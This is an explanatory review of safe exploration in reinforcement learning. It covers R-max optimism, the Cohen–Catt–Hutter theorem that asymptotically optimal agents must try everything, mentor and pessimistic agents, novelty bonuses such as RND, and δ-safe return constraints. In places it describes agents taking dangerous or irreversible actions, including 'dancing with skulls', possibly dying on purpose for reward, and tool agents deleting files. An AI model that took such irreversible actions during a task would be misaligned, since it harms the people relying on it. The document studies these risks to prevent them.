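In stay-or-try with γ = 0.99, an R-max agent with discounted rewards that knows what "stay" does values staying forever at 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Its model still gives the untried action the maximum reward of 1 on every future step, so "try" appears to be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent therefore tries in both versions. Trying is actually worth 99 in the Good version and 0 in the Bad version.

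R-max makes this comparison without considering how probable each version is, so it tries even if only one such environment in a million is Good. For an agent that took the probabilities into account, trying would be worth 99 times the probability of Good, so it would be the better choice only if that probability were above 50.5%.

Optimism also leads the agent to seek out untried actions that are far away. If the untried action is k steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, going there looks worth 100 × 0.99ᵏ, which is more than 50 for any k up to 68. The agent will therefore give up a secure reward and walk 68 steps to try an action whose outcome it doesn't know. If each of those steps required the right choice between two actions, an agent moving at random would almost never arrive.

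Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, observe that optimistic agents check whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether it is bad or very bad. They distinguish this from seeking uncertainty for its own sake. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent that always picks the most uncertain option takes the first, even though its highest possible return is below the second's lowest. An optimist takes the second, but would prefer a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85, because it considers only the upper end of each range.

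### Surviving the lessons

An optimistic agent can have a performance guarantee without any assumption that it can recover. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent with a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. The agent picks the environment on the list that promises the most reward, follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it, and then crosses it off. For a list of N environments, the agent is more than ε below optimal, judged from its current history, on at most

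N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. For the two versions of stay-or-try, with ε = 1, this limit is 921 steps. In the Bad version the agent needs only one, as under the PAC-MDP count: it tries, crosses Good off its list, and from then on acts optimally in the trap. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter concede that an agent can satisfy bounds of this kind by destroying itself.

In a random environment, one observation is rarely enough. Suppose an action kills the agent with probability 1% per use, and R-max requires 500 visits before it counts the action as known. The probability of surviving them all is

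0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

The agent does not become more careful, because its model values the action at 100 until the last of the 500 visits. For a 95% chance of surviving all 500, the risk of death per visit would have to be about 0.01%. At that risk, if the agent had 100 such actions to learn about, its chance of surviving would again be below 1%.

The rare agent that survives 500 uses of the action has never recorded a fatal outcome, so it estimates the risk at zero. If each use gives a reward of 0.6, the agent now values the action at 60 and prefers it to staying. With the true risk included, the action is worth only about 30.

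### Agents that must try everything

Exploration can create this danger even without optimism. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about any agent that explores enough to succeed in every environment, whatever its reason for exploring. The environments need not be MDPs and may depend on the whole history and change over time, as long as a computer could calculate their probabilities.

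Let h stand for everything the agent has seen so far, and scale values so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(h) − V_agent(h) → 0 with probability 1

as time passes. Both values start from the agent's current history, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal. Cohen and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

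The theorem relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The Bad version of stay-or-try satisfies this assumption because the best value there is 0.5, but the Good version violates it because X gives a reward of 1 forever.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability ε. For example, as long as an agent remains in W, it can enter X by choosing "try". An event that does not meet this definition has become inaccessible.

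According to the theorem, if the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. In the Bad version, entering X stays accessible as long as the agent is in W, so the agent will enter X with probability 1.

When the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that either the agent is destroyed or its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself would have lost a great deal of ability. They mention that psychiatric hospitals regard even a pen as a means of self-harm. They accept that the term would not suit a chess program.

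The word can also be too strong for other agents, because destruction counts as inaccessible even if its risk only shrinks towards zero. Suppose the first attempt at something kills the agent with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on. The agent then has a 50% chance of surviving infinitely many attempts, and it need not have lost any ability. A third possibility, besides death and helplessness, is that the environment becomes safer or somebody makes it safer.

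### Why the agent cannot stop exploring

The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. If a situation recurs forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan from that situation, for any number of steps, infinitely often.

Suppose the agent has pulled a lever 999 times without benefit and never pulls it again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the thousandth pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Whenever the lever is available in the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by pulling it, but by the No Heaven assumption it gets less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the requirement that it be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works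 for any number of pulls, and the proof extends it to longer plans one step at a time.

The theorem then follows from the survival calculation. If each execution of a plan causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that the event has not happened after n separate executions is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 500, this bound is the same 0.7%, and it approaches zero as n grows.

The proof does not depend on how likely the environment with the lucky lever is. The paper describes how one author wondered as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from a great enough height. The child thought this unlikely and did not try it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

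Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of V*(h) − V_agent(h) over time go to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes if they take up a vanishing share of its steps. The theorem for such agents therefore guarantees only that every event either happens or stops being "regularly accessible", meaning that no suitable situation recurs on a positive fraction of all steps. If the chance to enter X arose only on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a weakly optimal agent could decline it every time. In stay-or-try the chance arises on every step in W, so the weakly optimal agent also enters X.

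None of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss is optimistic. One uses posterior sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information. All three satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that results based on an "ergodicity assumption", by which they mean that the MDP is communicating, may have misled researchers about safe exploration. Under that assumption the theorem is harmless, because the agent can recover from everything it tries.

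### Mentee: leaving exploration to someone else

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. Mentee holds beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. Before each step, it estimates how much it would learn by following the mentor for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to yield the most reward.

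Cohen and colleagues prove that, if Mentee's planning horizon stays bounded, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's from the same position. Deferral fades because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, and deferring at a steady rate forever would give it unlimited information. Mentee's value catches up because it eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and would switch to that policy if it were better.

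The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability on each step, and a trap gave −30 on every step forever, so one step in a trap cancelled about 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents (the posterior-sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq), which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

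The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew the traps. It still shows that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps can be enough. However, Mentee's guarantees do not cover the actions it chooses itself, and Cohen and colleagues warn that it could generalise poorly and destroy itself on a step when it is not exploring.

### Other ways of exploring in stay-or-try

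Posterior sampling does take probabilities into account, because the agent acts on a guess drawn from its beliefs. But those beliefs do not change while it stays in W. If it starts with a 10% belief in Good, each draw has a 10% chance of sending it to X. If it draws every 459 steps, by which time 99% of the discounted weight has passed, it reaches X after about 4,100 steps on average. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that such an agent's value approaches the optimum on average, but adds that asymptotic optimality gives no incentive to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". The paper's proof of low regret also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

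Random exploration can also lead an agent into unknown states, although it does not seek them out. An agent that tries with probability 1% per step has a 0.7% chance of still being in W after 500 steps. If the agent explores less over time, picking one of the two actions at random with probability 1/t on step t, its chance of still being in W after 10,000 steps is about 0.6%. If that probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 36% chance of never trying. Never trying protects the agent in the Bad version, but means it misses half the available reward in the Good version.

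Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that explores with probability 1/t can also miss features of an environment that appear only at ever longer intervals. Such an agent doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal in every environment, but it still explores enough to fall into X.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward given its beliefs, and may stop exploring permanently. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that will either give a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never give any. If γ = 0.9 and the two possibilities start out equally likely, trying the unfamiliar action once early on raises the agent's value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failure on step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is about 1%, and trying it again has a value of at most 0.455, so the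 agent does best to keep taking the familiar action.

In the comments on Cohen's LessWrong post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right one.

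### Pessimism as the opposite rule

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the optimist's rule around. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until together they account for more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models:

maximise over policies π ( minimum over the chosen models ν of V_ν(π) ).

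An optimist would take the maximum over models as well. In stay-or-try, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 and a 10% belief in Good has to consider both Good and Bad, because Bad accounts for only 90% of its belief. The worst case is 0 for trying and 50 for staying, so it stays. It would try only if its belief in Good exceeded 95%.

The table shows each rule's average long-run reward per step when the agent starts in W without a return. Where beliefs matter, the agent gives Good a probability of 10%.

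| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 0 | 1 |
| Posterior sampling | 0 | 1 |
| Trying at random, 1% per step | 0 | 1 |
| Exploring at random with probability 1/t² | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Bayes-optimal with γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimism with β = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two figures in each row add up to 1 because the agent cannot tell the versions apart before it tries. If both versions are equally likely, optimism and pessimism do equally well on this measure. If the Bad version occurs nine times in ten, R-max averages 0.1 and the pessimistic agent averages 0.5.

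A pessimistic agent may never learn anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. The agent defers to the mentor when the value expected under a randomly sampled model of the world and the mentor is sufficiently higher than the agent's own worst-case value, or when that worst-case value is zero. The agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it defers less often over time.

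Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes a given event for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true environment. The constant c is the initial probability of a modified environment, relative to that of the true one. The modified environment behaves like the true one until the event happens and then pays nothing forever. As long as the agent takes this environment into account, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The proof thus uses the opposite of the lucky lever, an untested action that might ruin everything.

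Designers do not have to describe the event to the agent, but the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. For w = 1% and c = 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise w considerably. They also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The ideal agent is too demanding to compute in general, and its performance guarantee gives no time by which it will catch up with the mentor.

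### When is optimism justified?

Optimism makes sense where the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose the Bad X leads back to W with probability 10% per step, and one visit reveals X's reward. With γ = 0.99, trying X once loses about 5 units in the Bad version and gains 49 in the Good one, so trying X is worthwhile if the probability of Good is above 9%. This threshold rises to 34% if the return probability is 1%, and to 50.5% if the agent can never return. Parents use this when they arrange a child's surroundings so that, in Cohen and colleagues' example, the child might break an arm but not its neck.

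Prior knowledge can make a dangerous action unattractive even to an optimistic agent. If the agent knows that X pays at most 0.4 per step, trying is worth at most 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, and it stays in W. Such knowledge also undercuts the Try Everything Lemma, because an agent that may rule out the lucky lever can stop pulling it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued similarly that people need not prepare for the laws of physics to change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that such a change is very unlikely, but replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

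In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter posted in the same discussion, Rohin Shah described a middle course in which an agent with a model it has good reason to trust explores where it is unsure of the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow. Shah's example is trying a new food, which may taste bad but is very unlikely to be poisonous. The agent must therefore know about the danger before it knows about the reward. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action before taking it, which is possible only if experience in one state gives it information about others.

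Sunehag and Hutter suggest using both rules in turn. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In stay-or-try this leaves only "stay". But in a "Heaven or Hell" problem, where either action might be the fatal one, the first step rules out both and the agent has to reconsider them.

Research on constrained MDPs combines the two attitudes differently. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward, and has to keep the total cost below a limit. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), the agent overestimates the rewards and costs it is unsure about. It considers only policies that meet the limit under the inflated costs, and picks the one with the highest inflated reward. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded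 Constraint Violation* (2023) uses posterior sampling instead, and gives the agent a stricter limit than the real one, which is loosened as the agent gains experience.

If every step in the Bad X had a high cost, such an agent would overestimate the cost of the untested action and stay in W. It would be safe but would never discover the Good version. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) also considers the opposite, optimism about the safety limit itself, for tasks where some risk is acceptable in exchange for faster learning. The total violation of the limit then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grew as the square root of that number and each crash counted as one unit, 10,000 episodes could include 100 crashes. That may be tolerable in a simulator that resets for every episode, but an agent with a single body could not continue after the first crash.

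## Do novelty bonuses in deep reinforcement learning carry the same danger?

The records that R-max and UCRL2 keep are of little use to an agent that sees a video game as images, because it rarely sees the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy and the values, therefore often encourages exploration with a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching something unfamiliar. The idea comes from the theory of optimism, but the practical versions gradually lost the theory's guarantee. Agents trained with these bonuses still seek out rare situations, and dangerous situations are often rare.

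### From visit counts to prediction errors

In MBIE-EB, the algorithm of Strehl and Littman, the bonus for an action depends on n(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent estimates the action's value as

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ·Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a),

where r̂ and p̂ are the observed averages. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as the statistical error in those averages. If β is large enough, Q is very probably at least as high as the true optimal value, and the PAC-MDP proof depends on this. With γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then calls for a β of about 136 to cover the error for a single action with 95% confidence.

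Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the idea to images. They used a density model, which assigns each image x a probability ρ(x) based on the images seen so far. After one more look at x, the probability rises to ρ′(x). The pseudo-count N̂ is the number of earlier visits that would explain this rise:

N̂(x) = ρ(x)·(1 − ρ′(x)) / (ρ′(x) − ρ(x)).

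For example, if the probability rises from 1% to 1.09%, the pseudo-count is about 11. The bonus is β/√(N̂(x) + 0.01), where N̂(x) is the pseudo-count. The researchers set β to 0.05 after trying several values.

A β chosen this way no longer ensures that estimated values exceed the optimal ones. The bonus also depends only on the state, so an untried action in a familiar state gets no extra bonus. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the known guarantees still hold when pseudo-counts equal real counts. They were confident that similar proofs were possible for the general case, but did not give one. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory also requires the density model to learn more slowly over time.

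The timing of the bonus also differs. Like R-max, MBIE-EB gives an untried action a high value before the agent takes it, whereas a deep learning agent usually receives its bonus only when it arrives in a new state. It first has to get there through a random action, or because the state resembles one that was rewarding before. In stay-or-try, if the agent already knew that X gives no reward, the bonuses of Bellemare and colleagues would add up to only about 1.3 there, against 50 for staying in W. But the agent has to enter X to learn that it gives no reward.

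Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, replaced counts with a prediction error. One network, φ, condenses each image into a list of features. Another predicts the next features from the current ones and the agent's action. The bonus on step t is

(η/2)·‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η a scaling constant. The researchers trained φ by having it help a network infer the agent's action from the images before and after. The features can therefore leave out things that have nothing to do with the agent, such as leaves moving in the wind.

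This prediction error usually falls with experience, but at an unknown rate, so it gives little information about how wrong the agent's value estimates may be. Bellemare and colleagues had already argued that bonuses based on models of what happens next cannot, in general, have optimality guarantees.

Such bonuses also fail when events are random, because the error then never goes away. The standard illustration is a television showing white noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the features of Pathak and colleagues fail when there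 is a remote control, because the agent then causes the noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example where a count-based bonus also favours keeping a random display running, though the agent learns nothing about the world from it.

Random network distillation, or RND, avoids random targets. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a network f with random, fixed weights and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output on the images the agent had seen. The bonus for an image x is

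‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The error tends to be large for images unlike those in the training data, and it can fall to zero because f always gives the same output for the same image. But copying f has no connection to rewards or to the effects of actions, so a low error means only that the image resembles the training images. The method also divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the novelty returns vary, so the bonus's size doesn't reflect the reward the agent might be missing.

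### Early results on Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the main test for these methods. Its first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most earlier agents scored close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues trained agents with and without the bonus on five games that are hard to explore, with five runs each. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

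The RND experiments were much larger, with 128 copies of the game running in parallel and 1.97 billion frames in most runs, about a year of play at normal speed. The average final score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features scored only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because the game randomly repeated some of its actions, so it could never predict which side of the boundary it would be on.

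Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) note in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that novelty bonuses can distract an agent in games with plentiful rewards. They propose a method that reduces the bonus when the agent doesn't need it.

### Dancing with skulls

In a section of the RND paper called "Dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues describe how an agent often kept interacting with dangerous objects once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

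They suggest this may happen because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen a state, a dangerous state seen a hundredth as often as a safe one gets a bonus ten times as large. In one recorded episode, the bonus also rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

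This is an observation from watching agents play, not a measured rate, and the paper does not compare deaths with and without the bonus. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites it as a tendency to become "risk seeking" once the easy novelty has run out. The 2024 paper's method changes the bonus so that the set of optimal policies stays the same, but it does not limit the harm the agent may do while learning.

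### What the end of an episode hides

When an Atari agent loses its last life, the game restarts, which in effect adds a way back from X to W. Even fatal experiments therefore provide data for later attempts.

How strongly the agent avoids death also depends on how it adds up future reward. An episodic return stops at game over, so an agent that dies loses everything it expected to collect in the rest of the game. A non-episodic return continues into the next game, so the agent loses only the difference in expected return between its current position and a fresh start.

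Suppose an agent receives a novelty bonus of 0.1 per step where it is now, and 0.01 per step during the 100 steps it would need to get back there from the start. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of future bonuses is 10 from its current position and about 4.3 from the start. Dying therefore loses 10 under the episodic return and about 5.7 under the non-episodic one.

For RND, Burda and colleagues used non-episodic returns for novelty and episodic returns for the game score. They argue that a player attempting a tricky jump into a secret room can keep discovering things after a game over, and that an agent that treated a game over as the end of discovery might be too cautious. In runs with no game score, agents with non-episodic returns explored more rooms, and one found 21. However, a non-episodic return for the score could reward an agent for collecting an early prize and then dying on purpose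 to start again.

A real robot that is damaged beyond repair cannot start another episode, so the episodic value of zero is accurate. But an agent must learn this value from runs that ended in such damage, and a robot with a single body has none.

### When curiosity teaches an agent to survive

Curiosity can also make an agent avoid death. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. on curiosity alone. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward for doing so. They suggest that an agent killed early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being new to it.

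In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found the same effect in Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it tries to stay alive. They had removed the end-of-episode signal because in some games an agent can score well just by maximising its time alive. Without that signal, death was "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

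A simple inequality describes when a curious agent takes a risk. Let b be the extra bonus for a risky action, q the probability that it kills the agent, and V_alive and V_dead the discounted future rewards, including novelty, that the agent expects if it survives or dies. The agent takes the risk if approximately

b > q·(V_alive − V_dead).

In the example above, a 1% risk of death lowers the expected return by 0.1 in the episodic case and by 0.057 in the non-episodic case. A bonus of 0.08 would therefore outweigh the risk only for the non-episodic agent.

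A novelty bonus encourages survival when staying alive gives access to much more novelty or reward than starting again, as in Breakout. It encourages dangerous behaviour when the safe parts of the environment have become familiar, when the risk per attempt is small, or when the dangerous moment is unusually novel. The agents that danced with skulls had already collected the rewards they knew how to get, so they lost little by dying.

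The inequality uses what the agent expects, which may be wrong. The Mario level has a pit 38% of the way through, and crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in and died, and never learned that the level continued on the other side. It needed to survive the jump at least once to find out what it was losing. Similarly, it could learn to dodge enemies only because it could die many times.

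It also matters whether the bonus wears off. Some bonuses compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen, and others only with the current episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes one of the second kind, E3B:

b = φ(o)ᵀ·C⁻¹·φ(o), with C = Σ φ(oᵢ)·φ(oᵢ)ᵀ + λI.

Here φ(o) is the list of features of the current observation, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The sum covers earlier observations in the episode, and C resets at the start of each episode. If each state has its own feature, the bonus is 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of visits in the current episode, so the same skull becomes novel again in every game. With a bonus of 1/√n, jumping over the skull once in each of 100 games gives a total bonus of 18.6 if the count carries over between games, and 100 if it restarts each game.

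### Has anyone counted the harm?

There is little direct evidence. *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments* (Chen and Liu, 2023) gives the clearest comparison. A simulated vehicle had to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles, and it received a reward for reaching the far side and a penalty for a collision. Each agent trained for 50 episodes in each of ten runs. Parameter noise, one of the alternatives to novelty bonuses, explores by randomly changing the policy's weights at the start of each episode.

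| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration method | 2.0% | 31.7% |
| Parameter noise | 3.6% | 19.6% |
| RND | 5.2% | 47.8% |
| Safety filter | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| RND with safety filter | 71.4% | 1.4% |

RND raised the collision rate by 16 percentage points. The published outcomes for RND add up to 102.5%, so at least one is wrong, but the error is too small to explain the increase.

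After repeated collisions, the agent without a bonus learned to stay at the bottom of the area, where the obstacles couldn't reach it, but it was not skilled at avoiding them. RND's higher collision rate may come partly from leaving this refuge. The RND agent had about 9 collisions per successful crossing, while the agent without a bonus had about 16. Parameter noise led to fewer collisions than either, so exploration does not always make an agent less safe.

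The safety filter replaces a dangerous command with a similar one that keeps the vehicle away from obstacles. It needs a model of how the vehicle moves and the locations of the obstacles. With the filter in place, adding RND cut the training needed to reach a target score from 254 episodes to 23. The bonus was useful and nearly harmless because the filter dealt with the danger. However, this result comes from one simulated task in which every collision led to a reset.

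There appears to be no published count of violations with and without a novelty bonus in Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards that would suit this comparison. Researchers have instead tried adding an intrinsic cost that makes the agent more careful. The method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the agent's memory to add such a cost, and it kept violations at zero throughout training on a set of simulated movement tasks. In *AutoCost* (2023), agents that used only an intrinsic cost had far fewer violations than agents that used only the environment's own cost, but did not reach zero.

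Suitable measures already exist. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports how far an agent exceeds its cost limit on average during training. A score of 0.5 means the excess averaged half the limit. An average doesn't show how long a violation lasts, so *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. A thousand scattered unsafe steps and a single run of a thousand have the same average, but the single run looks more like a trap. The longest run still understates permanent damage if each episode starts with an undamaged agent.

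### Bonuses for robots and language models

Novelty bonuses are now used to train robots and language models, usually with limits on their size. *Venture* (2026) trains robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. It keeps the bonus after the robot has solved the task, since a faster solution may exist and a real robot's surroundings keep changing. It sets the bonus so that an average episode's novelty is worth a tenth of one success, and measured 0.04 to 0.05 over the next four rounds. A policy that gives up many successes for novelty therefore loses reward. But the limit compares novelty only with success, so it protects the robot from damage only if damage lowers the task reward.

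*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic motivation as one of five exploration strategies for language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that simple counts do not suit the large set of possible outputs, and that curiosity and RND need extra networks. It instead uses a bonus like E3B's, calculated from the language model's internal representations.

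*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers to which it assigned low probability. The bonus is the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens, capped at |r|/κ, where r is the task reward and κ is a constant, so an answer with zero task reward earns no bonus. If the model only answers mathematics problems, a strange answer does no lasting damage.

Agents that use tools could do more harm, but the published experiments mostly involve harmless actions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave an agent a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of text passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The agent trained without the bonus gained more new abilities, although a hardware problem ended the run with the bonus early. Retrieving a passage changes nothing in the environment, so this experiment could not have shown whether the bonus leads agents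 into traps.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalises repetition instead of rewarding novelty. The agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success each time it receives an observation it has already seen in the current episode. For episodes of a fixed length, this is equivalent to rewarding the number of different observations. On text-based household tasks, the agent without the penalty made an average of 9.87 further invalid actions after its first in an episode, compared with 4.65 for an otherwise identical agent with the penalty.

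Here, an invalid action is one the environment doesn't allow, such as using an object the agent isn't holding, rather than a harmful one. No published work appears to compare how often language-model agents take harmful or irreversible actions with and without a novelty bonus. To explain why the penalty helps, Dupty and colleagues assume that a failed action leaves the environment unchanged. On a real computer, an agent would be penalized for listing the same folder twice but not for deleting a file and getting a new message.

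## Can exploration be limited to places with a way back?

A novelty bonus draws an agent towards unfamiliar states whether or not it can leave them again. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed letting the agent explore freely as long as it could probably still return to where it started, a constraint that works with most such bonuses. Later methods keep this idea but differ in how the agent finds a way back before it needs one.

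### δ-safe policies

The agent starts in a home state s₀ with a belief β, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It follows an outbound policy until somebody recalls it at a random time T, perhaps because fuel is running low, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

E[ probability of reaching s₀ from S_T under π_r ] ≥ δ,

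where S_T is the agent's state at the moment of recall. The expected value covers both the agent's uncertainty about the environment and the chance events within it. Recall comes with probability 1 − γ on each step, so an outing lasts about 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

If the agent is certain that its environment is communicating ("ergodic", in the paper's terms), every policy is δ-safe and the constraint has no effect. Suppose instead that an agent in W believes there is a 60% chance that X has an exit. Staying in W is then δ-safe for any δ, but trying immediately is δ-safe only for δ up to about 0.6. The reward in X makes no difference, so if X has no exit, trying is just as unsafe in the Good version as in the Bad one.

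Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions and found a counter-example to each.

- **A list of safe states and actions.** Their example has a state and an action that occur both in a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and in one that ends in a sink with certainty. What matters is how often the agent takes the risk. An action with a 1% chance of a fatal fall is fairly safe once, but almost certainly fatal over 500 uses.
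- **A return policy for each possible MDP.** The way back may lead through one state or through another, with equal probability. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one to take. The definition therefore requires a single return policy for the whole belief.
- **A return policy for the average MDP.** Suppose the exit from X either always works or never works, with equal probability. Averaging gives an exit that works half the time, so the agent would get out sooner or later with probability 1. Its real chance is 50%, because if the first attempt fails, so will all the others.

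### From an NP-hard problem to a penalty

Finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause of a formula true. Each clause has three parts, as in "U₁ or not-U₂ or U₃". In the corresponding MDP, the agent travels from home to another state, and the way back passes through one of three states for each clause. The agent can leave such a state only if the matching part of the clause is true. It considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that could always tell whether the agent has a chance of returning could therefore also solve 3SAT.

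Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute. The agent does plan in the average MDP, but with a penalty for uncertainty on each step:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

P is the uncertain transition probability, and p is its average under the belief. The resulting value is provably never higher than the true probability of return.

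If there is a 0.8 probability that the exit from X always works and a 0.2 probability that it never works, the penalty is −0.32. The value v of X then satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2·v, which gives v = 0.6. The true chance of return is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of getting stuck at 40%, twice the true 20%. The researchers observed the same factor of two in one of their test grids.

The agent first finds the return policy with the highest such value from every state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus while keeping the lower bound on the chance of return at or above δ. Linear programming solves both problems.

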